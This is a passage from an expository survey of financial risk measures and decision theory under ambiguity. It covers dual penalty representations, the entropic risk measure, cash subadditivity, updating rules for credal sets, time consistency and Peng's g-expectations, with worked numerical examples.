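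1. For any payoff f, the payoff f + ρ(f) lies in A, and its expected loss under Q is Q(−f) − ρ(f). So α(Q) ≥ Q(−f) − ρ(f), which rearranges to ρ(f) ≥ Q(−f) − α(Q). The supremum in the formula is therefore at most ρ(f).
2. Take any number m below ρ(f). The payoff f + m still has positive risk, so it lies outside A. The set A is convex, and it is closed because a finite convex function of n numbers is continuous. Separation then gives weights w and a constant c with w(f + m) < c ≤ w(a) for every a in A.
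3. Raising one entry of an acceptable payoff leaves it acceptable. If the weight on that entry were negative, raising it far enough would push w(a) below c. So no weight is negative, and dividing by their total turns them into a distribution Q.
4. Every acceptable payoff then has an expected loss under Q that is below Q(−f) − m by at least some fixed amount. Hence α(Q) < Q(−f) − m, or Q(−f) − α(Q) > m. Since m can be as close to ρ(f) as we like, the supremum equals ρ(f).

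In the hedging example, p is the probability of outcome 1, and one unit of the hedge has expected gain 2p − 1. The penalty is the hedge's largest possible expected gain, which is 5(2p − 1) when p is above 1/2 and zero otherwise. For (20, −8), the worst distribution has p = 1, with an expected loss of 8 and a penalty of 5, so the risk is 3, as before. Föllmer and Schied work out the penalty for a market with discrete-time trading under convex constraints.

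The α built from the acceptance set is the smallest penalty function that represents ρ. If β also represents ρ, then β(Q) ≥ Q(−f) − ρ(f) for every f. When f is acceptable, ρ(f) ≤ 0, so β(Q) ≥ Q(−f). Taking the supremum over acceptable f gives β(Q) ≥ α(Q).

Other penalty functions can give the same ρ. An example is the earlier functional that takes the smaller of the expected value at p = 0.5 and 1 plus the expected value at p = 0.8. The obvious penalty is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.8 and infinite everywhere else. The smallest penalty rises in a straight line between those two points, so p = 0.65 has a penalty of 0.5. Including p = 0.65 with that penalty does not change ρ, because it contributes the average of what the two endpoints contribute, which never exceeds the larger of them.

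A convex risk measure is coherent exactly when its smallest penalty α takes only the values 0 and infinity, like the conjugate of a lower expectation. When A is a cone, scaling up any acceptable payoff with a positive expected loss under Q makes α(Q) infinite, and if there is no such payoff, α(Q) is 0. Conversely, if α takes only these two values, ρ is the largest expected loss over the distributions with α(Q) = 0, which is coherent. Larger penalties with other values can represent the same coherent measure. In the example with p in [0.3, 0.6], giving every p strictly inside the interval a penalty of 7 would not change any capital requirement, since the endpoints already give the worst cases.

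The formula extends to bounded payoffs on infinitely many outcomes much as the formula for coherent risk measures does. The Lebesgue property is one condition that ensures the probabilities are countably additive.

### The entropic risk measure

A regulator can also judge positions with a loss function that weighs large losses more heavily than small ones. Föllmer and Schied accept a position when its expected weighted loss under a model P stays below a threshold. Let a loss of x count as eˣ and set the threshold at 1. A payoff f is then acceptable when P(e^(−f)) ≤ 1. Adding cash m multiplies the left-hand side by e^(−m), so the smallest sufficient amount is

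ρ(f) = log P(e^(−f))

This is the *entropic risk measure*. Its penalty function is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P,

H(Q|P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero when Q = P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out.

To see why, write Z for P(e^(−f)) and define a new distribution T by tᵢ = pᵢe^(−fᵢ)/Z. T shifts probability from outcomes with high payoffs to outcomes with low ones. Writing out H(Q|T) and rearranging gives

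Q(−f) − H(Q|P) = log Z − H(Q|T)

The right-hand side is largest when Q = T, where it equals log Z = ρ(f). So the penalty formula holds, and T is the worst distribution. The same identity shows that no smaller penalty would work, because for any Q that gives positive probability to every outcome, we can choose f so that T = Q.

A parameter γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The risk measure becomes (1/γ) log P(e^(−γf)) and the penalty becomes H(Q|P)/γ, so a larger γ lowers the penalty for departing from P.

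The value of a payoff is the negative of its risk. With γ = 1, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has value −log((1 + 1/e)/2), or about 0.380. In the dual formula, this is the minimum of the mean plus the penalty.

| Probability of payoff 0 | Mean payoff | Penalty | Mean plus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.420 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
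| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For expected shortfall at the 5% level, the penalty on Q is zero if Q gives no event more than 20 times its probability under P, and infinite otherwise. The relative entropy penalty is positive whenever Q differs from P.

Homogeneity fails because the capital requirement can grow faster than the stakes. A bet on a fair coin that loses 0 or 1 needs capital of 0.620, and one that loses 0 or 10 needs 9.307, about 15 times as much. Multiplying a position by λ has the same effect on the capital per unit as multiplying γ by λ. According to Föllmer and Weber, the requirement tends to the expected loss as γ goes to zero and to the worst loss as γ grows.

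The entropic risk measure gives odd values for large gains. With γ = 1, a fair coin flip that pays nothing or a million is worth less than 0.694, because putting all the probability on the bad outcome incurs a penalty of only log 2. The parameter γ has a unit (one over dollars, if payoffs are in dollars), so someone has to choose it to suit the size of the positions. A coherent risk measure avoids this problem because it scales in proportion to the position.

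The entropic measure is also additive for independent positions. With γ = 0.01, a bond that loses 100 with probability 0.04 needs capital of 6.65, and two independent bonds of this kind need 13.29, exactly twice as much before rounding. Under expected shortfall, the pair needed much less capital than the two bonds did separately. Diversification still helps under the entropic measure, because two units of the same bond need 22.76.

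Expected utility also gives the number 0.380. Someone who has the utility function −e^(−x) and firmly believes that the coin is fair is indifferent between the bet and a sure 0.380. Conversely, if the negative of a monetary risk measure is a certainty equivalent (the sure amount with the same expected utility), the risk measure is entropic, with the expected loss as the limiting case. Föllmer and Weber credit de Finetti with the result behind this converse. As with expected shortfall, the alternative distributions need not reflect doubt about the model.

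### Variational preferences

Decision theory has an exact counterpart. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) weakened Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and obtained *variational preferences*, in which a person ranks acts by

U(f) = inf over Q of [Q(u(f)) + α(Q)]

where u is a utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case in which the penalty is 0 on a credal set and infinite outside it.

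The weaker axiom replaces certainty-independence, which covered mixtures with any constant in any proportions. It keeps the proportions fixed. If a person prefers one mixture to another when both contain the same constant, they must still prefer it when a different constant replaces the first in the same proportions. Changing the constant amounts to adding or removing a sure amount, so the weaker axiom corresponds to cash invariance. Homogeneity came from letting the proportions vary, which also changes the scale.

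The coin that pays 0 or 1 shows the difference. Suppose payoffs are in units of utility and the penalty is relative entropy with γ = 1. The coin is then worth 0.380, so the person prefers a sure 0.40. If each option is mixed half-and-half with a sure 0, the coin pays 0 or 0.5 and is worth 0.219, more than the sure 0.20, so the preference reverses. Mixing with a sure 10 instead gives 5.219 against 5.20, and the person still prefers the coin, because the reversal depends on the mixing proportions and not on the sure amount mixed in.

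Here u and α describe different attitudes. Föllmer and Weber associate the concavity of u with risk aversion and the convexity of the risk measure with aversion to uncertainty about the model. We can tell the two attitudes apart because an act assigns a lottery to each state. A person with linear u and an entropy penalty values a bet on the coin at 0.380 when the unknown state is the result of the toss, but values a lottery with stated odds of 1/2 at 0.5. A person with exponential utility and no doubt about the coin would pay 0.380 for either. This comparison identifies aversion to uncertainty, but Hill's difficulty with credal sets remains, because a low penalty on a distribution may reflect either the evidence for it or the person's caution.

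### When the interest rate is uncertain

Researchers dropped the homogeneity axiom first, then cash invariance. Under cash invariance, a dollar of capital and a dollar of payoff are interchangeable. But a bank sets aside capital today and the position pays off later, so the axiom makes sense only after the payoff is converted into today's money. The usual theory assumes that this conversion carries no risk.

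El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, reject this assumption. If the discount factor is random, discounting mixes the position's risk with interest-rate risk, and a bank hedges the two on different markets. If even the distribution of the discount factor is unknown, there is no single discounted position to assess. A bank could first find the capital needed at the future date and then discount it at the market price of a zero-coupon bond that pays 1 on that date, but only if such a bond exists.

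Suppose the discount factor D may be anything from 0.9 to 1 and may vary with the outcome. Let ρ₀ be an ordinary risk measure for discounted payoffs. A cautious regulator uses the worst discount factor:

R(f) = sup over D of ρ₀(Df)

The worst-case discount factor D is 0.9 where the payoff is positive and 1 where it is negative, so a sure gain of 10 is worth 9 today and a sure loss of 10 is worth −10. Under cash invariance with ρ₀(0) = 0, they would be worth 10 and −10.

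A bank that owes 10 at the future date needs capital of 10. If it adds a sure receipt of 10 at the same date, the requirement falls to 0, so the receipt counts in full. A second receipt of 10 brings the requirement down only to −9. Adding a sure amount m at the future date never reduces the requirement by more than m. That is the axiom that El Karoui and Ravanelli use in place of cash invariance, *cash subadditivity*:

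R(f + m) ≥ R(f) − m for every m ≥ 0

Cash-subadditive risk measures keep monotonicity and convexity. The reasoning behind them assumes that the discount factor D is at most 1, so it excludes negative interest rates.

Some risk measures are cash-subadditive for reasons other than uncertain interest rates. Robert Jarrow proposed measuring a firm's insolvency risk by the price of insurance against its losses, which is the discounted expected value of the shortfall. With no interest, insuring the bond that loses 100 with probability 0.04 costs 4. Adding 10 in cash reduces the possible loss to 90 and the price to 3.6. The price falls by only 0.4 because the cash reduces the insured loss only if the bond defaults.

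### Measures with total mass below 1

The dual formula for a cash-subadditive risk measure replaces probability distributions with measures μ that may add up to less than 1:

R(f) = sup over μ of [μ(−f) − α(μ)], where μ has total mass between 0 and 1

Constant payoffs show why cash subadditivity limits the total mass c of a measure μ to at most 1, while full cash invariance requires c to equal 1. The smallest penalty is α(μ) = sup over f of [μ(−f) − R(f)]. For a sure loss of m, μ(−f) is cm, and cash subadditivity gives R(−m) ≤ R(0) + m. The penalty is therefore at least (c − 1)m − R(0), which grows without limit as m increases when c is above 1. Under full cash invariance, a sure gain of m also gives a lower bound of (1 − c)m − R(0), which rules out every c below 1. Cash subadditivity does not give this second bound.

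Any nonzero μ can be written as cQ, with c between 0 and 1 and Q a probability distribution. Each term is then cQ(−f) − α(cQ), where c acts as a discount factor. The value −R(f) is the infimum of cQ(f) + α(cQ). An a-measure has the same form, with a constant b in place of the penalty α(cQ).

El Karoui and Ravanelli prove the formula by a trick that also explains the missing mass. They add one extra outcome, which can represent the default of the counterparty. A payoff on the larger space is a pair (f, x), where f is the payoff if there is no default and x is the payoff if there is. Then they define

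ρ̂(f, x) = R(f − x) − x

Adding m to both parts leaves f − x unchanged and lowers ρ̂ by m, so ρ̂ is cash-invariant. It is convex because R is, and monotone in x because R is cash-subadditive. The earlier theorem therefore applies to ρ̂ and gives ordinary probability distributions on the larger space. The original position pays nothing in default, so R(f) = ρ̂(f, 0). Restricting each distribution to the original outcomes leaves a measure with mass below 1, and the missing mass is the probability of default.

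When D lies in [0.9, 1], a payoff of 10 that is made only if there is no default has ρ̂(10, 0) = R(10) = −9. If the 10 is paid even in default, then ρ̂(10, 10) = R(0) − 10 = −10, so it is worth its full amount.

The dual cannot always separate uncertainty about discounting from uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose ρ₀ is the expected loss for a fair coin and D is in [0.9, 1]. The measures with zero penalty give each side of the coin a weight between 0.45 and 0.5. For the payoff (10, −10) the worst weights are 0.45 and 0.5, so the position is worth −0.5, although its undiscounted expected value is 0. These weights could come from a fair coin with a discount factor of 0.9 on the first side and 1 on the second, or from a coin with probabilities of about 0.474 and 0.526 and a constant discount factor of 0.95. Both give the same μ, and so the same value for every payoff. *Risk assessment for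 uncertain cash flows* (Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner, 2012) analysed uncertainty about the model and about discounting together, for payments at several dates.

### Quasiconvex risk measures

Once cash invariance is gone, convexity itself needs a fresh argument. The principle that diversification shouldn't increase risk suggests a weaker condition called *quasiconvexity*:

R(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ max(R(f), R(g))

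Quasiconvexity means that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the riskier of the two. Hamel (2018) notes in *Monetary Measures of Risk* that quasiconvexity and convexity are equivalent for cash-invariant risk measures. If we add ρ(f) in cash to f and ρ(g) in cash to g, both positions have risk 0, so by quasiconvexity their blend has risk at most 0. Removing the cash from the blend then gives ρ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ tρ(f) + (1 − t)ρ(g), which is convexity. Cash subadditivity is too weak for this argument, which needs full cash invariance. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Montrucchio (2011) therefore studied risk measures that are quasiconvex and cash-subadditive.

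For example, let a bank's capital requirement be its expected loss, capped at 10 because a guarantor covers anything beyond that. A position with no gain or loss requires no capital, and a sure loss of 20 requires 10. An equal mix of the two is a sure loss of 10, which also requires 10. This satisfies quasiconvexity, but convexity would allow at most 5. The requirement is also cash-subadditive, because an extra dollar lowers it by at most a dollar.

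A quasiconvex measure still has a dual formula. For each level r, the positions with R(f) ≤ r form a convex acceptance set, which has its own convex risk measure and its own penalty α(Q, r). A position has risk at most r when its expected loss under every Q is at most α(Q, r). Solving for the smallest such r gives the formula that Föllmer and Weber report:

R(f) = sup over Q of r(Q, Q(−f))

where r(Q, s) is the smallest level r at which α(Q, r) is at least s. For a convex risk measure that is cash-invariant, r(Q, s) is simply s − α(Q). In the general case the dual loses this separate penalty. Each distribution comes with a whole increasing function of its expected loss, instead of a single number to subtract.

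For the capped requirement, only the bank's own distribution P matters, and r(P, s) is the smaller of s and 10. No line cs − b stays below this function everywhere. Its slope would have to be at least 1 to stay below s for very negative s, and at most 0 to stay below 10 for large s. So no list of measures with constants can represent this requirement as a supremum.

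## Updating and time consistency before infra-Bayesianism, 1993 to 2010

The duality theorems concern the values an agent assigns to payoffs once, with the information it has at the start. When more information arrives, the agent has to revise those values, and with a credal set the revision can overturn its earlier plans. *Time consistency* is the property that rankings made before and after the information arrives do not conflict. Economists looked for updating rules that ensure it, and finance researchers looked for capital requirements that satisfy it.

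Another of Ellsberg's thought experiments shows the conflict. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The probability of red is 1/3, the probability p of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − p. The table lists payoffs in the order red, black, yellow.

| Bet | Payoff | Lower expectation at the start | After learning "not yellow" |
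| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | (1, 0, 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 0 |

At the start, a bet on red beats a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow beats a bet on red or yellow. Most people choose the same way. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow, 0 in the first pair and 1 in the second. Under expected utility, this shared amount could not affect the choice, a property called the *sure-thing principle*, but here changing it from 0 to 1 reverses the choice.

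### Updating each distribution separately

Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and can still choose between red and black. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. Given "not yellow", the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which ranges from 1/3 when p = 2/3 to 1 when p = 0. So red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow also paid 1, an agent who planned to bet on black now wants to switch to red.

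This makes information harmful. An agent that foresees the switch knows it cannot carry out the plan "black or yellow", worth 2/3, because it will change to "red or yellow", worth 1/3, once it learns whether the ball is yellow. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to avoid learning this.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived this way of updating from axioms on preferences. Under her main axiom, if a payoff f is worth exactly a sure amount y after the event, then a bet that pays f when the event happens and y when it does not must be worth y at the start. For the bet on red, y is 1/3, and (1, 0, 1/3) has lower expectation 1/3. For the bet on black, y is 0, and (0, 1, 0) has lower expectation 0. The reversal occurs because the rule compares red and black as if yellow paid 1/3 in one case and 0 in the other, but in the agent's plan yellow paid 1 in both.

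Pires defends the rule as cautious, arguing that an agent shouldn't discard a distribution that might be the true one. She concedes that it keeps distributions under which the observed event was very unlikely.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn of 120 balls to explain why no other rule of the same type would help. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice between red and black is the same in both pairs of bets. If the updated preference depends only on payoffs that are still possible, a property called *consequentialism*, the agent must choose the same colour both times. So the agent has to give up Ellsberg's preferences, consequentialism or time consistency. Some philosophers and economists take such dynamic problems as a reason to reject every departure from a single probability. Hill replies that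 any such weakness has to be weighed against the advantages these departures have in handling evidence.

### Completing payoffs off the event

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a family of update rules in 1993 that start from the original preferences. To compare two payoffs after an event E, the agent first gives them a common *off-event payoff* g, the amount received if E does not happen. Then

f ranks above f′ after E exactly when L(f on E, g off E) > L(f′ on E, g off E)

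where L is the original lower expectation. The ranking after the event is a ranking that the agent already had, but it depends on g.

As Pires describes the proposal, g is the same for every decision, and Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting it to the best possible prize. The agent is then disappointed that E happened, as a pessimist would be. They showed that this choice of g gives a *maximum-likelihood* rule, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave E its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + p, which is highest at p = 2/3, so afterwards red is worth 1/3 and black 2/3.

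That preserves the plan to bet on black when yellow pays 1. But when yellow pays nothing, the agent had planned to bet on red and now switches to black. A fixed g therefore moves the reversal to the other pair of bets.

Maximum likelihood and prior-by-prior updating also do badly under complete ignorance. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls, the proportion of black can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent draws with replacement. After one black ball, prior-by-prior updating still allows every proportion above 0, so a bet on black for the next draw is still worth 0. A thousand black balls in a row would not change this. Maximum likelihood keeps only the proportion 1 after the first ball, so the agent is certain that the next ball will be black. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposed a more general rule that includes both as special cases and avoids their problems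 with complete ignorance. Under his rule, the agent keeps the conditional beliefs that inspire more confidence and gives up the others.

The reversal disappears from both pairs of bets only if g is the payoff in the agent's own plan. If yellow was going to pay 1, the agent compares (1, 0, 1) with (0, 1, 1) and bets on black. If yellow was going to pay 0, the agent compares (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0) and bets on red. Two agents with the same credal set and the same observation may therefore choose differently if their plans differed. Hanany and Klibanoff credit Mark Machina (1989) with the general point that, outside expected utility, consistent updating must depend on more than the observed event.

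The dependence on g has a further cost. With yellow paying 1, a payoff of r on red and s on black is worth

min over p of [r/3 + ps + (2/3 − p)]

The bet (0, 1) on red and black is worth 2/3, and so is (2, 0). If the payoffs are doubled, (0, 2) is still worth 2/3, because the worst case is now p = 0, but (4, 0) is worth 4/3. No credal set on red and black can represent this ranking, because doubling the payoffs of two bets never changes how lower expectation ranks them. The formula attaches the constant 2/3 − p to the measure with weights 1/3 and p. A measure with such a constant is an a-measure, a form that the infra-Bayesian update keeps.

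Hanany and Klibanoff wanted to keep credal sets. They proved that no update rule that produces lower expectations can preserve the ranking of every pair of feasible payoffs that agree off the event. So they required only that the payoff the agent chose at the start remain at least as good as any feasible alternative that agrees with it off the event. Some rules meet this requirement, and the ones they characterize apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the credal set.

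Their most inclusive rule works as follows in the 90-ball urn. If the agent planned to bet on red, with yellow paying 0, and learns that the ball is not yellow, it first finds the distributions under which red was at least as good as black. These are the ones where black has probability p ≤ 1/3. The agent then computes the planned bet's expected value given "not yellow" under each of these, and keeps every distribution that gives at least the lowest of those values. The probability of red given "not yellow" now ranges from 1/2 to 1. If the agent had planned to bet on black, with yellow paying 1, the same steps would give black a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. In both cases the agent still prefers the bet it planned.

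An even chance of red and black would also support both plans, but no single updated belief does so once the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 0.6 on either red or black and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. At the start the hedge is worth 0.2 when yellow pays 0 and 0.6 when yellow pays 1, so the agent still plans on red in the first case and on black in the second. After the news, the agent will stick with red only if it gives red a probability of at least 0.6, and with black only if it gives black at least 0.6. No single belief can meet both conditions, so the updated set must depend on the plan and on the alternatives that were available.

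### Rectangular sets

Another approach keeps consequentialism and prior-by-prior updating, but allows only credal sets for which the two together cause no preference reversals. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed it in economics in 2003 and called the condition on the sets *rectangularity*. Freddy Delbaen studied the same condition in finance and called the sets that satisfy it *m-stable*.

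Suppose we learn whether an event E happened. Any distribution can then be split into the probability of E and the conditional distributions given E and given not-E. A credal set is rectangular if these parts can be recombined freely. So if the set contains P and Q, it also contains the distribution that takes the probability of E from P and the conditional distributions from Q. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, call this operation *pasting*.

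Ellsberg's urn fails this test. When p = 0, "not yellow" has probability 1/3, and red is certain given that the ball is not yellow. When p = 2/3, "not yellow" has probability 1, and red has probability 1/3 given that the ball is not yellow. Pasting the first probability of "not yellow" to the second conditional gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the opposite combination gives it a probability of 1, although the known probability of red is 1/3.

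The *rectangular hull* is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set. For the urn, it allows any probability e from 1/3 to 1 for "not yellow", combined with any conditional probability r from 1/3 to 1 for red given "not yellow". The original set is a line segment in the triangle of all distributions, and the hull is a quadrilateral with corners (1/3, 0, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0), (1/9, 2/9, 2/3) and (1, 0, 0).

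| Bet | Lower expectation, original set | Lower expectation, rectangular hull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

With the hull, the agent prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow from the start, so it has no preference to reverse later. But this consistency requires the agent to discard known facts about the urn. Exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, yet the hull includes the possibility that none are.

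How much harm the rectangular hull does depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the agent will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular. Every distribution in the set gives red probability 1/3, and the probability of black given "not red" takes every value from 0 to 1, so pasting adds no new distributions. Whether a credal set is rectangular therefore depends on what the agent will learn and when, and an agent who doesn't know this in advance can't tell which hull to form.

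### The recursion for risk measures

In finance, the same question arises for capital requirements. A *dynamic risk measure* is a sequence ρ₀, ρ₁, … in which ρₜ(f) is the capital that f requires given the information at date t. At date 0, ρ₁(f) is still uncertain. Each ρₜ is monotone and cash-invariant, where any amount known at date t counts as cash.

The sequence is time-consistent if a position that needs no more capital than another tomorrow, in every case, also needs no more today. Acciaio and Penner give the equivalent recursion, which for today and tomorrow is

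ρ₀(f) = ρ₀(−ρ₁(f))

The right-hand side of the recursion replaces the position f by its value tomorrow, −ρ₁(f), and then measures the risk of that value. By cash invariance, −ρ₁(f) requires capital of ρ₁(f) tomorrow, the same as f, so time consistency makes the two requirements equal today as well. Conversely, suppose the recursion holds and one position requires at least as much capital as another in every state tomorrow. Then, by monotonicity of ρ₀, it also requires at least as much today. In continuous time, Peng's g-expectations give a family of time-consistent risk measures.

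The recursion fails for the urn when the agent updates each distribution separately. The bet on black or yellow has risk −2/3 at the start. Tomorrow the bet's value is 1 if the ball is yellow and 0 if not. The recursion requires the risk of that payoff to be −2/3 as well, but it is 0, because there may be no yellow balls.

Acciaio and Penner also give the corresponding condition on penalty functions, which several authors, including Föllmer and Penner (2006), had proved. Let α₀₁(Q) be the penalty that ρ₀ charges Q when it considers only payoffs settled tomorrow, and α₁(Q) the penalty that ρ₁ charges tomorrow. Provided each ρₜ is continuous from above, which is automatic with finitely many outcomes, the risk measure is time-consistent exactly when

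α₀(Q) = α₀₁(Q) + the expected value of α₁(Q) under Q

for every Q. So the total charge against a distribution is the charge for what it predicts about tomorrow plus the expected charge for what it predicts afterwards. For a coherent risk measure each penalty is 0 or infinite, and the sum is 0 only if both parts are. A distribution is then in the credal set exactly when its forecast of tomorrow's news and its later conditional forecasts are each allowed. This is rectangularity again.

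Acceptance sets have a matching rule, which Acciaio and Penner attribute to Delbaen. A position is acceptable today exactly when it splits into a part that is settled tomorrow and acceptable today, and a part that will be acceptable tomorrow in every case.

Expected shortfall fails the test. The earlier example had four equally likely payoffs, −8, 0, 4 and 8, and an expected shortfall of 4 at α = 1/2. Suppose two coin tosses determine the payoff, which is −8 or 8 if the first lands heads and 0 or 4 if it lands tails. After the first toss, the worst half of the remaining cases is a single outcome, so the requirement is 8 after heads and 0 after tails. A second position pays −7 if the first toss lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so its requirement after that toss is 7 or −1. This is lower than the first position's requirement in both cases, yet today the second position's requirement is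 7 and the first's is only 4.

Acciaio and Penner report that no choice of later risk measures repairs this, so today's requirement has to change. One repair defines the risk measure recursively, applying expected shortfall one step at a time from the final date back to today. In the example, this raises today's requirement for the first position from 4 to 8. In the dual formula, the caps on how far Q may depart from the model apply at each step, so they multiply. At the 5% level, an event can have up to 20 times its model probability after one step and up to 400 times after two. Like the rectangular hull, the repaired measure uses a larger credal set.

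Weaker conditions may be enough for a regulator. *Rejection consistency* means that ρ₀(−ρ₁(f)) is never above ρ₀(f), so tomorrow's change in the requirement is an acceptable risk today. Prior-by-prior updating gives the opposite inequality, called *acceptance consistency*. Under it, a position that will be acceptable tomorrow in every case is acceptable today, but one that is acceptable today may need more capital tomorrow. For example, the black-or-yellow bet with a fee of 0.5 is worth 1/6 at the start and −0.5 once it is known that the ball is not yellow.

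The entropic risk measure satisfies the full recursion. With γ = 1, e^(ρ₁(f)) is the conditional expected value of e^(−f), and averaging it over tomorrow's news gives the unconditional expected value of e^(−f). The same calculation works for any constant γ. Acciaio and Penner show that the measure is only rejection-consistent if γ falls over time, and only acceptance-consistent if γ rises.

### Risk measures that depend only on the distribution

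A risk measure is *law-invariant* if it gives the same value to any two payoffs with the same distribution. Expected shortfall and the entropic measure are law-invariant. A bank needs this property if it estimates risk from data on gains and losses. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that law invariance is almost incompatible with the recursion.

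Their model has an infinite sequence of dates, with a new independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, at each one. They call a dynamic risk measure *relevant* if a position that loses some fixed amount on an event of positive probability, and otherwise breaks even, always requires capital today. The theorem concerns families ρ₀, ρ₁, … that are monotone, cash-invariant and normalized so that ρₜ(0) = 0. Such a family is time-consistent and relevant, with ρ₀ law-invariant, if and only if there is a number γ, greater than −∞ and possibly equal to +∞, such that at every date t

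ρₜ(f) = (1/γ) log E[e^(−γf) | information at t]

where E is the expected value under the model. This is the entropic risk measure at each date, with negative γ also allowed and with the expected loss and the worst loss as the cases γ = 0 and γ = ∞. The family is convex exactly when γ ≥ 0, and coherent exactly in those two cases.

Part of the reason is that these conditions make risk additive for independent payoffs. Let f depend only on tomorrow's random number and g only on the next day's. Law invariance and relevance together make tomorrow's requirement for g a constant, ρ₀(g). The recursion and cash invariance then give ρ₀(f + g) = ρ₀(f − ρ₀(g)) = ρ₀(f) + ρ₀(g). This rules out expected shortfall at 5%, which gives credit for diversification: it required 80 for one of the earlier bonds but 103.2, rather than 160, for two independent ones.

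The proof approximates payoffs with small-step random walks. It starts with a fair coin toss that gains or loses ε, and chooses γ so that the capital required for the toss is the same under the entropic measure as under ρ₀. Adding that capital to each toss gives a random walk whose steps each have zero risk, and by the recursion, the walk stopped at any bounded time also has zero risk. With a suitable stopping rule, the distribution of the walk's final position approximates that of any bounded payoff. Since ρ₀ is law invariant, the walk's risk then approximates the payoff's, and letting ε shrink to zero shows that ρ₀ equals an entropic measure on all bounded payoffs.

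Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two periods are enough for the theorem. They argue that the theorem's version of law invariance is too strong for a setting with dates, because it ignores when uncertainty is resolved. They require equal risk only for payoffs that have the same distribution and reveal information in the same way over time. Under a mild continuity condition, the relevant time-consistent measures are exactly those that work backward, applying some law-invariant risk measure to the conditional distribution at each step. Step-by-step expected shortfall belongs to this larger class. For the payoffs −8, 0, 4 and 8, it requires 4 if both coins land tomorrow, and 8 if one lands tomorrow and the other the day after.

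## Peng's nonlinear expectations, 1997 to 2019

The dynamic risk measures described so far move in steps, but prices in many financial models move continuously. Shige Peng introduced the *g-expectation* for the continuous setting in 1997, defining it through an equation that runs backward in time. About ten years later he started instead from the expectation functional itself and obtained a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for sets of distributions. Peng works with upper expectations, so it helps to read his payoffs as losses.

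### Backward equations and uncertain drift

*Brownian motion* is the standard model of a continuous random path. It starts at 0, and its change over any period of length h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, independently of everything before. A random walk that moves up or down by √h with equal probability every h units of time approximates it well.

Most equations with random shocks start from a known value today and run forward. A *backward stochastic differential equation* starts at the other end, from a payoff ξ that depends on the Brownian path W up to a final date T. The unknown is the value Yₜ of that payoff at each earlier date:

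Yₜ = ξ + ∫ₜᵀ g(s, Yₛ, Zₛ) ds − ∫ₜᵀ Zₛ dWₛ

The unknowns Y and Z may depend only on the path of W so far. Z measures how strongly the value responds to the next movement of W, and the function g, called the *driver*, adjusts the value for that exposure. With g = 0, Yₜ is the ordinary conditional expected value of ξ. If g doesn't change too steeply in y and z, the equation has exactly one solution. If g(s, y, 0) = 0 as well, a sure payoff c is worth c at every date, and Y₀ is called the g-expectation of ξ.

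The driver κ|z| gives an upper expectation. On the random walk, let u and d be the values after a move up and a move down. Then Z is (u − d)/(2√h), and the value one step earlier is

(u + d)/2 + κ|Z|h = (u + d)/2 + κ√h |u − d|/2

This is the largest value of pu + (1 − p)d over all p within κ√h/2 of 1/2. A walk with p = 1/2 + κ√h/2 moves up by κh per step on average, a drift of κ per unit of time. So the g-expectation is the upper expectation over all drifts between −κ and κ.

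The drift may depend on the path. Let κ = 0.5 and h = 1/4, so that p lies between 0.375 and 0.625, and let the payoff be the distance of the walk from 0 after two steps, which is 0 or 1. The largest expected payoff is 0.625 after a move up, with upward drift, and also 0.625 after a move down, with downward drift. The value at the start is therefore 0.625, whereas a constant p of 0.625 gives about 0.53.

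In continuous time, for any drift θ between −κ and κ, W is a Brownian motion plus the accumulated drift under the distribution with that drift. Taking expected values in the equation under this distribution gives Y₀ = E_θ[ξ] + E_θ[∫(κ|Z| − θZ) ds]. The last integral is never negative, and it is zero when θ equals κ times the sign of Z, so Y₀ is the largest of the expected values E_θ[ξ]. For example, the payoff W_T has Z = 1 and value κT.

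Because p varies freely at each step, this set of distributions is rectangular, and g-expectations are time-consistent. Denis, Hu and Peng recount in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* (2008) that Chen and Epstein proposed g-expectations for robust valuation in 2002, with drifts in a general set K. The driver is then the largest value of kz over k in K. Other drivers give functionals that aren't sublinear. For example, with g = γz²/2, the solution is (1/γ) log E[e^(γξ)], the entropic risk measure of a loss ξ.

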